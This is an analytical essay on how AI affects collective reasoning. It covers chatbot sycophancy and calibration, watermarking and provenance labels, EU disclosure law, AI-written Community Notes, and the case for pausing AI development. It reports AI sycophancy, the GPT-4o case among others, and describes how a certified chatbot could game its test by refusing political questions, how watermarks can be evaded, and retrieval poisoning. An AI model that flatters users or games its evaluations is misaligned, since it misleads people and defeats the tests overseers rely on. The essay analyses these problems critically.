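Some ignorance about long-run effects doesn't cancel out. Greaves discusses a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments rest on different evidence, so nobody can justify assuming that the change is equally likely to be good or bad and then ignoring it. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

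Efforts to improve collective reasoning have the same structure. Suppose a project to improve AI forecasting would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it mostly helped governments notice dangers, and raise it by 1 point if it mostly helped them develop weapons. The project is worth doing if the chance of the good outcome is more than one in three. If the evidence allows any probability from 0.25 to 0.6, the expected effect ranges from a 0.25-point increase in risk to a 0.8-point reduction, so the project is worth doing on some reasonable forecasts but not on others. Greaves tentatively suggests that in such a case there may be no definite fact about whether a person ought to act, which would explain why these choices feel so uncomfortable.

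Philosophers have criticized this view from both sides. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. In an online discussion of a related paper, *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, one commenter objects that a rational person always has some exact probability, however uncertain they are, and can act on it. In the example, someone who settled on 0.4 would go ahead. This lets one person decide what to do, but it doesn't help people with different probabilities agree.

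Greaves also offers some support to people who want to act. Governments face complex cluelessness when they decide whether to go to war or raise taxes, and individuals face it when they choose a degree or decide whether to have children. Most people use their judgement and accept that the choice is partly arbitrary, and few would admire someone who never decided anything. Doing nothing about AI and collective reasoning doesn't avoid the problem, because it also has long-run effects that nobody can weigh.

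The comparison is imperfect because a student who picks the wrong degree can change course, while a mistake about AI might be permanent. That is a reason to prefer actions people can undo, but not a reason to wait if waiting might also do permanent damage.

Asking about something narrower than "better reasoning" also helps. A system that alerts health ministries sooner to unusual clusters of illness could be useful to a government that wants to hide an outbreak, but it would do little to help anyone make a pathogen. If reasonable estimates of the probability that such a project helps ran from 0.6 to 0.9, with the same benefit and harm as before, going ahead would be the better choice across the whole range.

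## What can be done to steer it, and how well do the measures work?

Companies, governments and volunteers already try to protect collective reasoning by changing chatbots, marking AI-generated content, correcting false posts and paying for original reporting. The evidence on these measures is uneven. Researchers have tracked hundreds of millions of reposts to measure the effect of corrections, but hardly anyone has tested whether a more honest chatbot leaves its users better informed a year later.

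### Changing the chatbots

Training can make a chatbot less sycophantic. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its own test, which used prompts designed to provoke them. Many users missed the warmth of GPT-4o and protested when OpenAI withdrew it, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

Developers can also train a chatbot to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Most tests discourage this, because they count right answers and treat "I don't know" as a failure. In 2025 OpenAI researchers compared two models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts:

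| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher than the other model if only right answers count, although it was wrong almost three times as often. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the other model −4. Changing the scoring is easy, but a chatbot that declines half of all questions may lose users to one that guesses.

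Even wrong links make people trust an answer more, so a developer would need to check that each linked page supports the claim before showing the link.

Another approach is to make users think before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who were trying to cut carbohydrates from meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) likewise concludes from the wider research that people accept wrong suggestions from AI unless something deliberately slows them down.

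Explanations may even worsen over-reliance, because people can be satisfied by a coherent reason and stop checking. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Cognitive Agency Surrender* and propose showing users where several AI systems disagree, but they have not tested the idea on users. Enríquez and colleagues point out that people may prefer validation to challenge, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction will tend to remove the features that make people think.

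### Marking what AI makes

The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, so that tampering can be detected. The record can provide evidence of where a photograph came from, but a genuine photograph can still have a false caption.

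The record also has to reach the reader. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video carrying such a record to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and only in a description they had to open. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Information Integrity* (2026) divides the information ecosystem into creation, consumption, design and distribution, and incentives, and in this case the measure worked at creation but failed at distribution.

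A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. For text, a secret key can split the possible next words into two equal lists at every step, and the model favours one list. A person writing 200 words would pick about 100 from the favoured list. A watermarked text of the same length might contain 140, a count that fewer than one in ten million human texts would reach by chance. If someone rewrites half the words, the count drops to about 120, and a detector with a threshold set low enough to catch the rewritten text would also wrongly flag roughly one human text in 350. Anyone running an open-weight model can usually switch the watermark off.

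Even a label that reaches the reader may not do much. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people believe them slightly less, whether the headlines were true or false. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found in 2025 that policy arguments persuaded Americans just as well when a label said AI had written them. Both results make sense if people judge a bare headline partly by its source but an argument by its reasons. Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled content. In experiments published in 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false ones seem more accurate.

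### What European law now requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this marking compulsory. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the Act.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
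| Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers, meaning those who use the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

The extra four months come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Breaching Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

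A voluntary code sets out how to comply. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, was not on the list. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that companies can comply in other ways and that signing does not guarantee compliance. The draft code called for several layers of marking because no single technique was enough.

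It is too early to measure what the law has achieved, but its limits are clear from the text. Article 50 covers where content comes from but does not require it to be true. According to Weil's *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the duty to disclose AI-written text lapses if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This exemption is reasonable for a newspaper, but it may also cover a marketing agency whose owner skims each article before publishing it, and the made-up Google update could have spread without any label.

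### Crowd-written corrections

Community Notes on X lets volunteers propose short notes to go under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar schemes.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from the spring of 2023. They compared each post that received a visible note with a blend of similar posts that never did. After a note appeared, posts got about 46% fewer reposts than they would have without it. Over a post's whole life, the note cut reposts by just over 11%, because about three quarters of them came before the note. The same note would have cut the total by about 23% if it had appeared when half the reposts were still to come.

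*Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, a larger study from the University of Giessen, found an even stronger effect on later spread, a 61% reduction across 237,180 posts. It also found that notes nearly doubled the likelihood of authors deleting their posts. Here too, notes often came after the most viral stage.

Community Notes perform worse in emergencies. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), from a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, gives a median delay of more than 15 hours. ISD found that during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. If each note cut its post's total reposts by 11%, and all the posts in the sample were equally popular, reposts of the whole sample would have fallen by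 about 1%.

AI could shorten the wait. X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, though human volunteers still decide which ones appear. In the first seven months, AI wrote 7.4% of all notes, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that by June 2026 a single system built by SpaceXAI was producing 52% of the notes that appeared. They also report that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI systems began proposing them. Part of that rise might have happened without AI.

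R Street found that AI notes reached the public at more than twice the rate of human ones. But AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, which may be easier to correct. When Li and Bakker (2026) compared their own AI writer with people on the same posts in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 13% of the AI's notes reached the public, compared with 18% of the human notes. They attribute the gap to timing, because when a post had both kinds of note, the human one had usually been written first and so collected more ratings.

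Individual raters found the AI's notes more helpful than human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's lead was about 0.10 among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. It had little or no lead on posts about AI-generated content, where AI notes might be needed most. These scores measure how helpful raters found the notes, not whether they are accurate. The best evidence of accuracy is a study of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate, but it predates the AI writers.

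A shortage of raters may now be the main limit on how many notes appear. A note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes had fewer. An AI could write a thousand notes in the first hour of a hurricane, but volunteers would still have to read and rate them.

### Paying for facts and testing the answers

Original reporting has benefits that its readers don't pay for. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in 2020 that after an American local newspaper closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, probably because nobody was watching how officials spent the money. On $100 million of debt, that is up to $110,000 a year.

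Reference works also have a measurable effect on research. Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley commissioned new Wikipedia articles on chemistry and published a randomly chosen half of them. Later research papers drew more on the published articles than on the ones held back. A modest grant for encyclopedia writing can therefore influence science, and now also the chatbots that use the encyclopedia.

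Deciding who should pay is harder. Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram there. Governments can pay directly, but then newspapers depend on the people they are supposed to investigate.

Independent tests of chatbots cost much less. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. The broadcasters compete with chatbots for an audience, so it would help if others repeated the test.

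Slant is harder to test than accuracy, and an answer that seems slanted may still be right. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans in 2025 to judge models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left, but less so when the researchers had told the model to be neutral.

### Why good tools may not be enough

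David Collingridge described the difficulty of controlling technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 2022 a regulator could have set terms for chatbots before most people had used one, but almost none of the research on sycophancy or offloading existed. Researchers are now publishing that work, but chatbots are already part of search engines, offices and schools. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* recommends steering such systems before they become entrenched, which means acting on predictions of harm.

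The dilemma has exceptions. Governments controlled CFCs half a century after companies began to sell them, because substitutes were feasible. Collingridge advised favoring choices that stay easy to correct. A ministry could do this by keeping staff who can do the work without AI and by avoiding dependence on one supplier. Another response is to slow the technology itself until there is better evidence of its effects.

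Metrics also lose their value once people are rewarded for scoring well on them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. X lets an AI writer post more notes if it has a higher hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Suppose a writer posts 200 notes on disputed political claims, with a hit rate of 5%, and 100 on obvious fakes, with a hit rate of 30%. Its overall rate is about 13%. If it stops writing about politics, its rate rises to 30% and it can post 500 notes a day. The rule saves volunteers' time, as X intended, but it also rewards AI writers for avoiding the most divisive claims.

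Governments can use measures meant for checking the truth to control what counts as true. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets a minister order people to publish a correction, and several of the first orders went to opposition politicians and critics of the government. The original post usually stays up beside the correction, and people can appeal to a court, but the minister who decides that a post is false may be the one it criticises.

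People who distrust an authority have reason to distrust its corrections. Suppose someone gives a rumour a 50% chance of being true, and thinks officials would deny it 95% of the time if it were false and 80% of the time if it were true. A denial should lower their belief only to 46%. If they thought officials would deny a true rumour just 5% of the time, the same denial should lower it to 5%. Better wording can't overcome this distrust, but a different messenger might. Adam Berinsky found that corrections of the rumour about "death panels" in Barack Obama's health reform worked best when they quoted a Republican politician, who had no party reason to defend the reform.

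### A certified neutral chatbot

A chatbot that a government had certified as neutral would have all of these problems. Such certification is plausible, since in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out, but his opponents would have named different ones.

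Suppose a government-appointed panel writes 1,000 test questions and certifies any chatbot that answers them accurately and without bias. The panel first has to define bias. Giving both sides equal space would be fair on whether to lower the voting age, but misleading on whether vaccines contain microchips. Following the experts would fix the vaccine answer, but it would once have certified chatbots that repeated the mistaken belief that stress causes most ulcers.

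Developers would then train their chatbots to pass the test. A chatbot might answer single questions like the panel's carefully but still flatter people in long conversations, which the panel doesn't examine. If the panel marked down biased answers but not refusals, the safest strategy would be to refuse anything political. The next government could also appoint a new panel, and companies that relied on the certificate for their business would find it hard to object.

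The certificate might also fail to reach the people who most need it. Suppose every chatbot gives wrong answers 10% of the time, and certification brings this down to 6%. The 60% of people who trust the government use certified chatbots. The other 40% move to a rival that advertises itself as free from government control and is wrong 18% of the time. The average error rate rises to 10.8%, and the two groups have less in common than before. If the rival's error rate stayed at 10%, the average would fall to 7.6%, so the result depends on how people who distrust the government react.

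A government could avoid much of this by paying several independent groups to test chatbots and publish every question and answer, without setting a pass mark. Reviewers from opposing parties could rate the answers, as they do in Community Notes. People could still choose whichever tester flattered their side, but no single office would decide what counts as accurate, and others could catch a tester's mistakes.

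### Measures worth taking either way

Some measures, such as public testing of chatbots, make sense whether AI helps or harms collective reasoning. If chatbots are mostly reliable, tests give people a reason to trust them, and if not, tests reveal the fault. Critics say that developers will train for published tests and that every tester has opinions. Keeping some questions secret until after each round partly addresses the first objection, and having several testers partly addresses the second.

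Having cameras sign their recordings helps against both forgery and the liar's dividend, because a signature can help defend a real video that a politician calls fake. But if viewers come to expect signatures, they may dismiss real footage from a cheap phone that doesn't add one. A signature could also identify someone filming the police in a dictatorship. The signing standard therefore has to let people leave out their names, and editors have to remember that a missing signature doesn't prove a recording is fake.

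Reporting and reference works are worth paying for even if AI becomes an excellent research assistant, because it will still need new facts to work with. The main objection is that funding could give politicians influence over what is published. Grants that follow a fixed formula, such as an amount per reporter employed, give ministers less to bargain with, though someone must still decide who counts as a reporter.

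Health agencies and election offices can explain likely falsehoods before they spread. In experiments, this reduced belief in the falsehoods. It may also make people suspicious of true information, so any campaign should measure belief in both.

Professionals can also keep practising without AI. America's aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, because reliance on autopilots could erode their skills. Critics reply that when AI improves results, as it did for the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, practising without it harms the people being served. Hospitals can avoid most of that harm by having doctors practise on recorded cases, including some in which the software was wrong.

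## Would slowing AI development protect the information ecosystem?

Public tests, new laws and better training for professionals take years to set up, while chatbots change every few months. Slowing AI down might give these measures time to work. But "slowing AI" can mean three policies with quite different effects.

In a training pause, developers temporarily stop training more capable models but keep selling existing ones. In a release delay, they continue training but hold new models back, usually to test them or to let others prepare. Google plans to give Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its strongest frontier model, to selected cybersecurity experts before releasing it more widely, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A use restriction limits what people may do with released models, for example by keeping chatbots out of exams or banning fake videos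 of candidates.

### Which harms need a better model?

A training pause can only prevent harms that depend on models nobody has trained yet, but most of the ways AI could damage collective reasoning already work with released models.

| Mechanism | What released models can already do | What more capable models might add |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Shift opinions in a few minutes, even when the model is small enough for a laptop | Somewhat larger shifts |
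| Sycophancy | Flatter users, if developers train them on users' approval | More or less flattery, depending on how developers train them |
| Cognitive offloading | Answer most everyday questions | More kinds of work that people can hand over |
| Cheap text | Write fluent articles at almost no cost | Very little |
| Fake evidence | Imitate faces and voices convincingly | Fakes that get local slang and private jokes right |
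| Retrieval poisoning | Repeat claims that someone has planted on web pages | Better judgement of sources, which would reduce the harm |
| Improved reasoning tools | Rebut conspiracy theories, draft corrections and check references | Better forecasts and better advice on hard questions |

In March 2023, the best-known call for a training pause, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. If they had stopped, and the pause had lasted until now, people could still have filled the web with machine-written articles, because GPT-4 already wrote fluently. Companies could still have trained it to flatter, and programmers could still have left Stack Overflow for private chats with it. The main difference would probably have been in video, because convincing AI video arrived later.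 A pause that covered video models might have prevented many of the fake videos of candidates in the 2026 midterms. But the world would also lack the forecasting systems that now compete with the best human forecasters.

The effect of a pause on training would also depend on what counts as training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, amount to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. With larger training runs and better algorithms included, progress has been equivalent to multiplying computing power by more than thirty each year. If those rates held, a three-year pause that banned only new main training runs would still allow a 27-fold gain, compared with about 27,000-fold at full speed. Progress would be far slower, and the gains might end sooner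 without new models to build on. But developers could still make their existing chatbots more persuasive or more agreeable during the pause, as well as more accurate.

Delaying a release works better for catching sycophancy, because testers can look for it before the public uses the model. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its release. It said it released the model anyway because other tests and user trials looked good. A delay would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate what the testers noticed.

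### A billion users, and models nobody can recall

The number of people using chatbots can grow without any new model. In June 2026 OpenAI reported a billion monthly ChatGPT users. By December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion users, though many of them must also use ChatGPT. Google is merging its AI answers with ordinary search, so people may soon get AI answers without choosing to.

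People are also handing over more tasks to AI. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run continuously, monitor a user's email and calendar, and act without waiting for a prompt. It has since added them to its $20-a-month plan. Business pressures would continue during a training pause. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that advertising on ChatGPT reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days. Advertising pays for free access for many people who could not afford a subscription, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them chatting.

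Open-weight models limit what any slowdown can achieve, because anyone may have already downloaded a copy. If a company deletes a model from its website, the downloaded copies still work, and their owners can retrain them or remove their safeguards. A government can punish someone for using such a model to deceive voters, but it can't take away their ability to do so.

These models are also close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on its index of capabilities was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and suggests the gap is almost twice as large as public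 tests show. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, but this picture is incomplete because the index tests models in a simple standard setup, not with the software people normally use for tasks such as coding.

The lag also varies by subject. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it was six to seven months for hacking skills in October 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that models small enough to run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less.

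Suppose closed developers agree to hold every new model back for six months, while open-weight developers stay four months behind the true frontier and release immediately. The best model available to the public would then be an open-weight one, which no company could monitor or withdraw. The delay would move some users from models with safeguards to models without them. This assumes that open-weight developers make progress independently. If they train partly on the answers of released closed models, the delay would slow them too.

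Restrictions on how AI is used can apply to existing models, and a few companies serve most ordinary users. A rule about flattery or advertising that bound only OpenAI and Google would cover well over a billion people. It would do little to stop a propagandist running an open-weight model on a private server. Such restrictions are therefore better suited to harms that nobody intends, such as sycophancy and careless offloading of thinking to AI, than to deliberate deception.

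Even ordinary users may get around a strict rule. In 2023 ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. But the order did lead OpenAI to add privacy controls and an age check to get the service back.

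### Stuck with mediocre AI?

A training pause could also do harm if it came when models were good enough to flood the web and flatter their users but not to check facts reliably. This is plausible because flooding is much easier than checking. A spammer who publishes 1,000 articles loses almost nothing if 900 are poor, but readers soon ignore a fact-checker that is often wrong.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims in a news feed are false. A checker that catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the true claims will produce 67 warnings, of which only 27% are right. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, about 65% of its warnings would be right. A modest improvement in the model could therefore determine whether people find its warnings useful, and a pause in AI development might come just before that improvement.

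In a fictional scenario that takes the fear of mediocre AI to its extreme, a company called Vastum replaces architects with a chatbot whose buildings are cheap and attractive but miserable to live in. Other businesses replace their experts too. When scientists object, AI companies use their control of the media to discredit them, and scientific journals start accepting papers written by AI. People rely on AI for so much of their thinking that they can no longer tell good work from bad. Eventually, an AI system connected to America's nuclear weapons mistakes some balloons for missiles and starts a war. The writer calls this outcome very unlikely and means the story as a warning about trusting AI with work it does badly.

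So far, AI has improved more widely than in the story, where it gets better at coding and exams but makes little progress in most other fields. On Epoch AI's test of visual and spatial reasoning, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Assembling a bookcase is much simpler than designing a block of flats, but a pause that began now would still leave AI well above the level in the story.

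It also assumes that the people who choose AI don't suffer from its mistakes. Vastum's customer profits while his tenants live with the black mould, because the government has abolished nearly all legal liability for bad buildings. Where liability survives, mistakes are expensive. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a document that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Many lawyers have still done the same since, so a small fine doesn't stop everyone.

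The last step in the story requires a government willing to let software launch a nuclear attack. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement isn't binding, and it wouldn't stop an officer from believing a false warning from an AI system, but it makes that last step less likely.

A training pause would weaken one of the forces behind the events in the story. Investors put up with Vastum's losses because the company assures them that the AI will get better. If everyone knew that no better model was coming for three years, a company would have to sell the AI it had. Its customers would have time to learn the AI's faults, and their trust might come closer to matching its actual reliability.

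It is less obvious that better AI would leave people with fewer false beliefs, because people check less when mistakes are rare. Suppose people ask chatbots 10 billion questions a week. If 10% of the answers are wrong and users catch half of the mistakes, 500 million wrong answers go unnoticed. With a better model that is wrong 4% of the time, users might catch only a tenth of the mistakes, and 360 million would go unnoticed. The older model would leave fewer mistakes unnoticed only if its users caught more than 64% of them. The film-trivia experiments suggest that they would catch far fewer, so the better model would still mislead people less often. But its remaining mistakes would probably be on harder questions, where a wrong answer may matter more.

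The worry about mediocre AI was more serious in 2023 than it is now. A 2024 model was good enough to talk many people out of conspiracy theories, and by June 2026 a single AI system was writing about half of the Community Notes that appeared on X. Developers could keep improving such tools during a pause that allowed work on existing models. Switching to the newest model doesn't always help much anyway, since the links in Google's AI Overviews became less reliable after one such switch. A pause would do more harm in forecasting and research, where better models have brought clear gains. The loss is harder to judge in long-term strategy, where Wei Dai sees hardly any progress, because nobody knows whether more capable models would have helped.

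### What institutions could do with the time

The main argument for slowing down is that people and institutions adapt at their own pace, however fast AI develops. In 2020 an important meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring the regulator to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance may have contributed to the delay. Some of this delay is wasteful, but advance notice also gives critics time to read the evidence and object.

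Courts and schools take much longer to adapt. In August 2025 the committee that drafts evidence rules for American federal courts published a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence. Such changes usually take two or three years to come into force, and a chatbot may go through several versions in that time. Pocket calculators became cheap in the 1970s, but the SAT, the main American university entrance test, did not allow them until 1994, partly because teachers had to agree on which skills pupils still needed to practise by hand. If a new curriculum takes four years to write, it will be four changes out of date when it reaches the classroom if AI changes substantially every year, but only one if AI changes every four years.

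Individuals also learn habits that stop working. For example, people can no longer spot an AI-made picture by looking for strange hands, because image generators now draw hands well. During a long training pause, researchers could also follow the same models for years and find out whether their effects on users build up or fade. The pause would also have to limit updates to existing models, since developers can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal without training a new one.

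Other pressures on collective reasoning would continue during a pause. American newspapers are closing at a rate of more than two a week, according to researchers at Northwestern University, and were closing at a similar rate before ChatGPT appeared. At two a week, more than 300 would close during a three-year pause. Hostility between supporters of America's two main parties has also been growing for decades. A country could therefore reason worse after a pause than before it, even if the pause helped.

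Institutions might also waste the time a pause gave them. Governments had well over a decade to respond to social media and did fairly little, though they had no deadline. If a pause made AI seem less urgent, education ministries might put off rewriting their exams until the pause was nearly over. Tying the pause to particular tasks, such as finishing the evidence rules and repeating public tests of chatbots, would make that less likely. Some of this work doesn't require a pause, since schools can set exams that students take without AI this year.

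## Would a pause lower catastrophic risk once collective reasoning is counted?

The usual argument for a pause is that it gives researchers time to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and gives governments time to write rules and train inspectors. But society will also change during a ten-year pause, and it may be better or worse at judging danger by the time it builds advanced AI, meaning AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe by itself.

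### A break-even example

Suppose that building advanced AI today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of preparation cuts the risk by 5% of its value, so that it falls from 20% to 19% in the first year. Meanwhile, changes in collective reasoning raise the risk by a fraction *g* each year, or lower it if *g* is negative. After *t* years:

*risk = 20% × (0.95 × (1 + g))ᵗ*

| Yearly effect of changes in reasoning | Risk after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
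|---|---|---|---|
| Improving reasoning cuts the risk by 3% | 13.3% | 8.8% | 3.9% |
| No change | 15.5% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Worsening reasoning adds 3% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| Worsening reasoning adds 7% | 21.7% | 23.6% | 27.7% |

A pause lowers catastrophic risk as long as worsening reasoning raises it by less than about 5.3% a year. That limit is the same whether the starting risk is 2% or 60%, because preparation and worsening reasoning both change the risk in proportion to its size. Someone arguing that a pause would backfire in this way has to show that worsening reasoning raises the risk faster than preparation lowers it, not only that society is getting worse at reasoning.

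Nobody has measured either rate. The difference between 3% and 7% determines whether a ten-year pause helps, and researchers could not distinguish the two using any existing study of chatbots or social media. They would first have to convert a change in test scores or opinions into a change in the chance of catastrophe.

Preparation also probably gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose preparation cuts the risk by 5% in the first year and the cut shrinks by a tenth each year, while worsening reasoning adds 3% a year. The risk then falls to 18.8% after six years, but climbs back to 19.3% after ten and reaches 23% after twenty. A pause of a few years could therefore still make sense if reasoning declines moderately, but that decline could be a strong argument against a very long pause.

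Other dangers continue during the wait. If they carried a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, the ten-year total in the 3% case would rise from 16.1% to 17.8%, which is still lower than the risk from building now. At 0.8% a year, the total would be 22.6%, which is higher than the risk from building now. These dangers count against waiting only if advanced AI that went well would end them. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) describes a similar model by Binder, in which the best time to build is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly background risk.

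Only the extra delay a pause adds matters in this comparison. If advanced AI were five years away without a pause, people would live through those five years of better or worse reasoning either way. A pause might also slow the decline in collective reasoning a little, although most of the harm comes from models that companies have already released.

### Pausing now, to learn how

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI pause*, argues for pausing as soon as possible. She thinks stopping will take a while, so people who plan to stop at the last moment will overshoot. She argues that a first pause would make later ones easier, because the machinery for pausing would exist and people would no longer believe it was impossible. Grace also thinks much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would become more active after seeing institutions change the course of a technology. Finally, she argues that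 nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that by the time everyone is sure, it will be very late to begin a pause.

Readers criticised the claim about practice the most. One argued that the world may be no readier for another pandemic after Covid-19, because opponents of lockdowns have had years to organise. Others replied that a pause in AI research would barely affect most people's daily lives, and that Covid also taught governments how to produce vaccines quickly. Another reader thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. A further objection was that most of the benefit comes from building the systems to verify a pause, which countries can do without pausing. This seems right about inspections, but building those systems alone wouldn't show the public that a pause can happen.

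Readers also disagreed about how long stopping would take. One expected years of campaigning, two rounds of international talks and then an agreement that took effect two years later. Another thought the US government could get about 80% of the way to a pause by ordering the big American laboratories to stop and working out the details afterwards, and cited its recent controls on Anthropic's Fable model as evidence that it can act quickly. These estimates are compatible, because a national order can take effect much sooner than a treaty. But an order that only blocks public release lets companies keep developing models internally, where fewer outsiders can examine them.

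The argument for seeking a pause soon depends heavily on whether collective reasoning is getting worse. One of Grace's readers warned that campaigning for a pause will become much harder once AI can fill the internet with persuasive articles against it. If people will get worse at agreeing on dangers, today's society may have the best chance of agreeing to a pause, but the argument for hurrying is weaker if AI will make them better at it.

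### Pausing later, when AI can help

The opposite view on timing came up in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a 2026 online discussion of Forethought's essays on improving the long-run future. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, was the guest, but it was mostly Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, and a commenter who argued about pausing. The commenter was probably Wei Dai, since the comments repeat warnings Dai has given for years.

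The commenter wanted a pause now, to give people time to work out how AI could become good at philosophy and ethics before anyone relied on its advice. Davidson replied that a pause would plausibly achieve ten times as much on such problems if it came when AI was capable enough to help solve them. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now, and he thinks pausing shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing useful. He also thinks the total time available for pausing is limited, because less careful developers may catch up and people alive today want the benefits of AI.

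The commenter asked why there could be only one pause. They also doubted that AI would help much by then, because it might be much better at convincing people than at getting hard questions right. Davidson answered that AI had been "pretty good" at philosophy and strategy so far. He expects it to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, because philosophers need only think, without waiting for experimental results.

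Dai has explained elsewhere why more thinking may not be enough. Each philosophical argument leads to objections, and each objection to replies, yet people who have read the same literature still reach opposite conclusions. AI could add arguments faster than anyone can read them. People would be tempted to let it supply the conclusions too, especially if faster technological progress were raising urgent questions.

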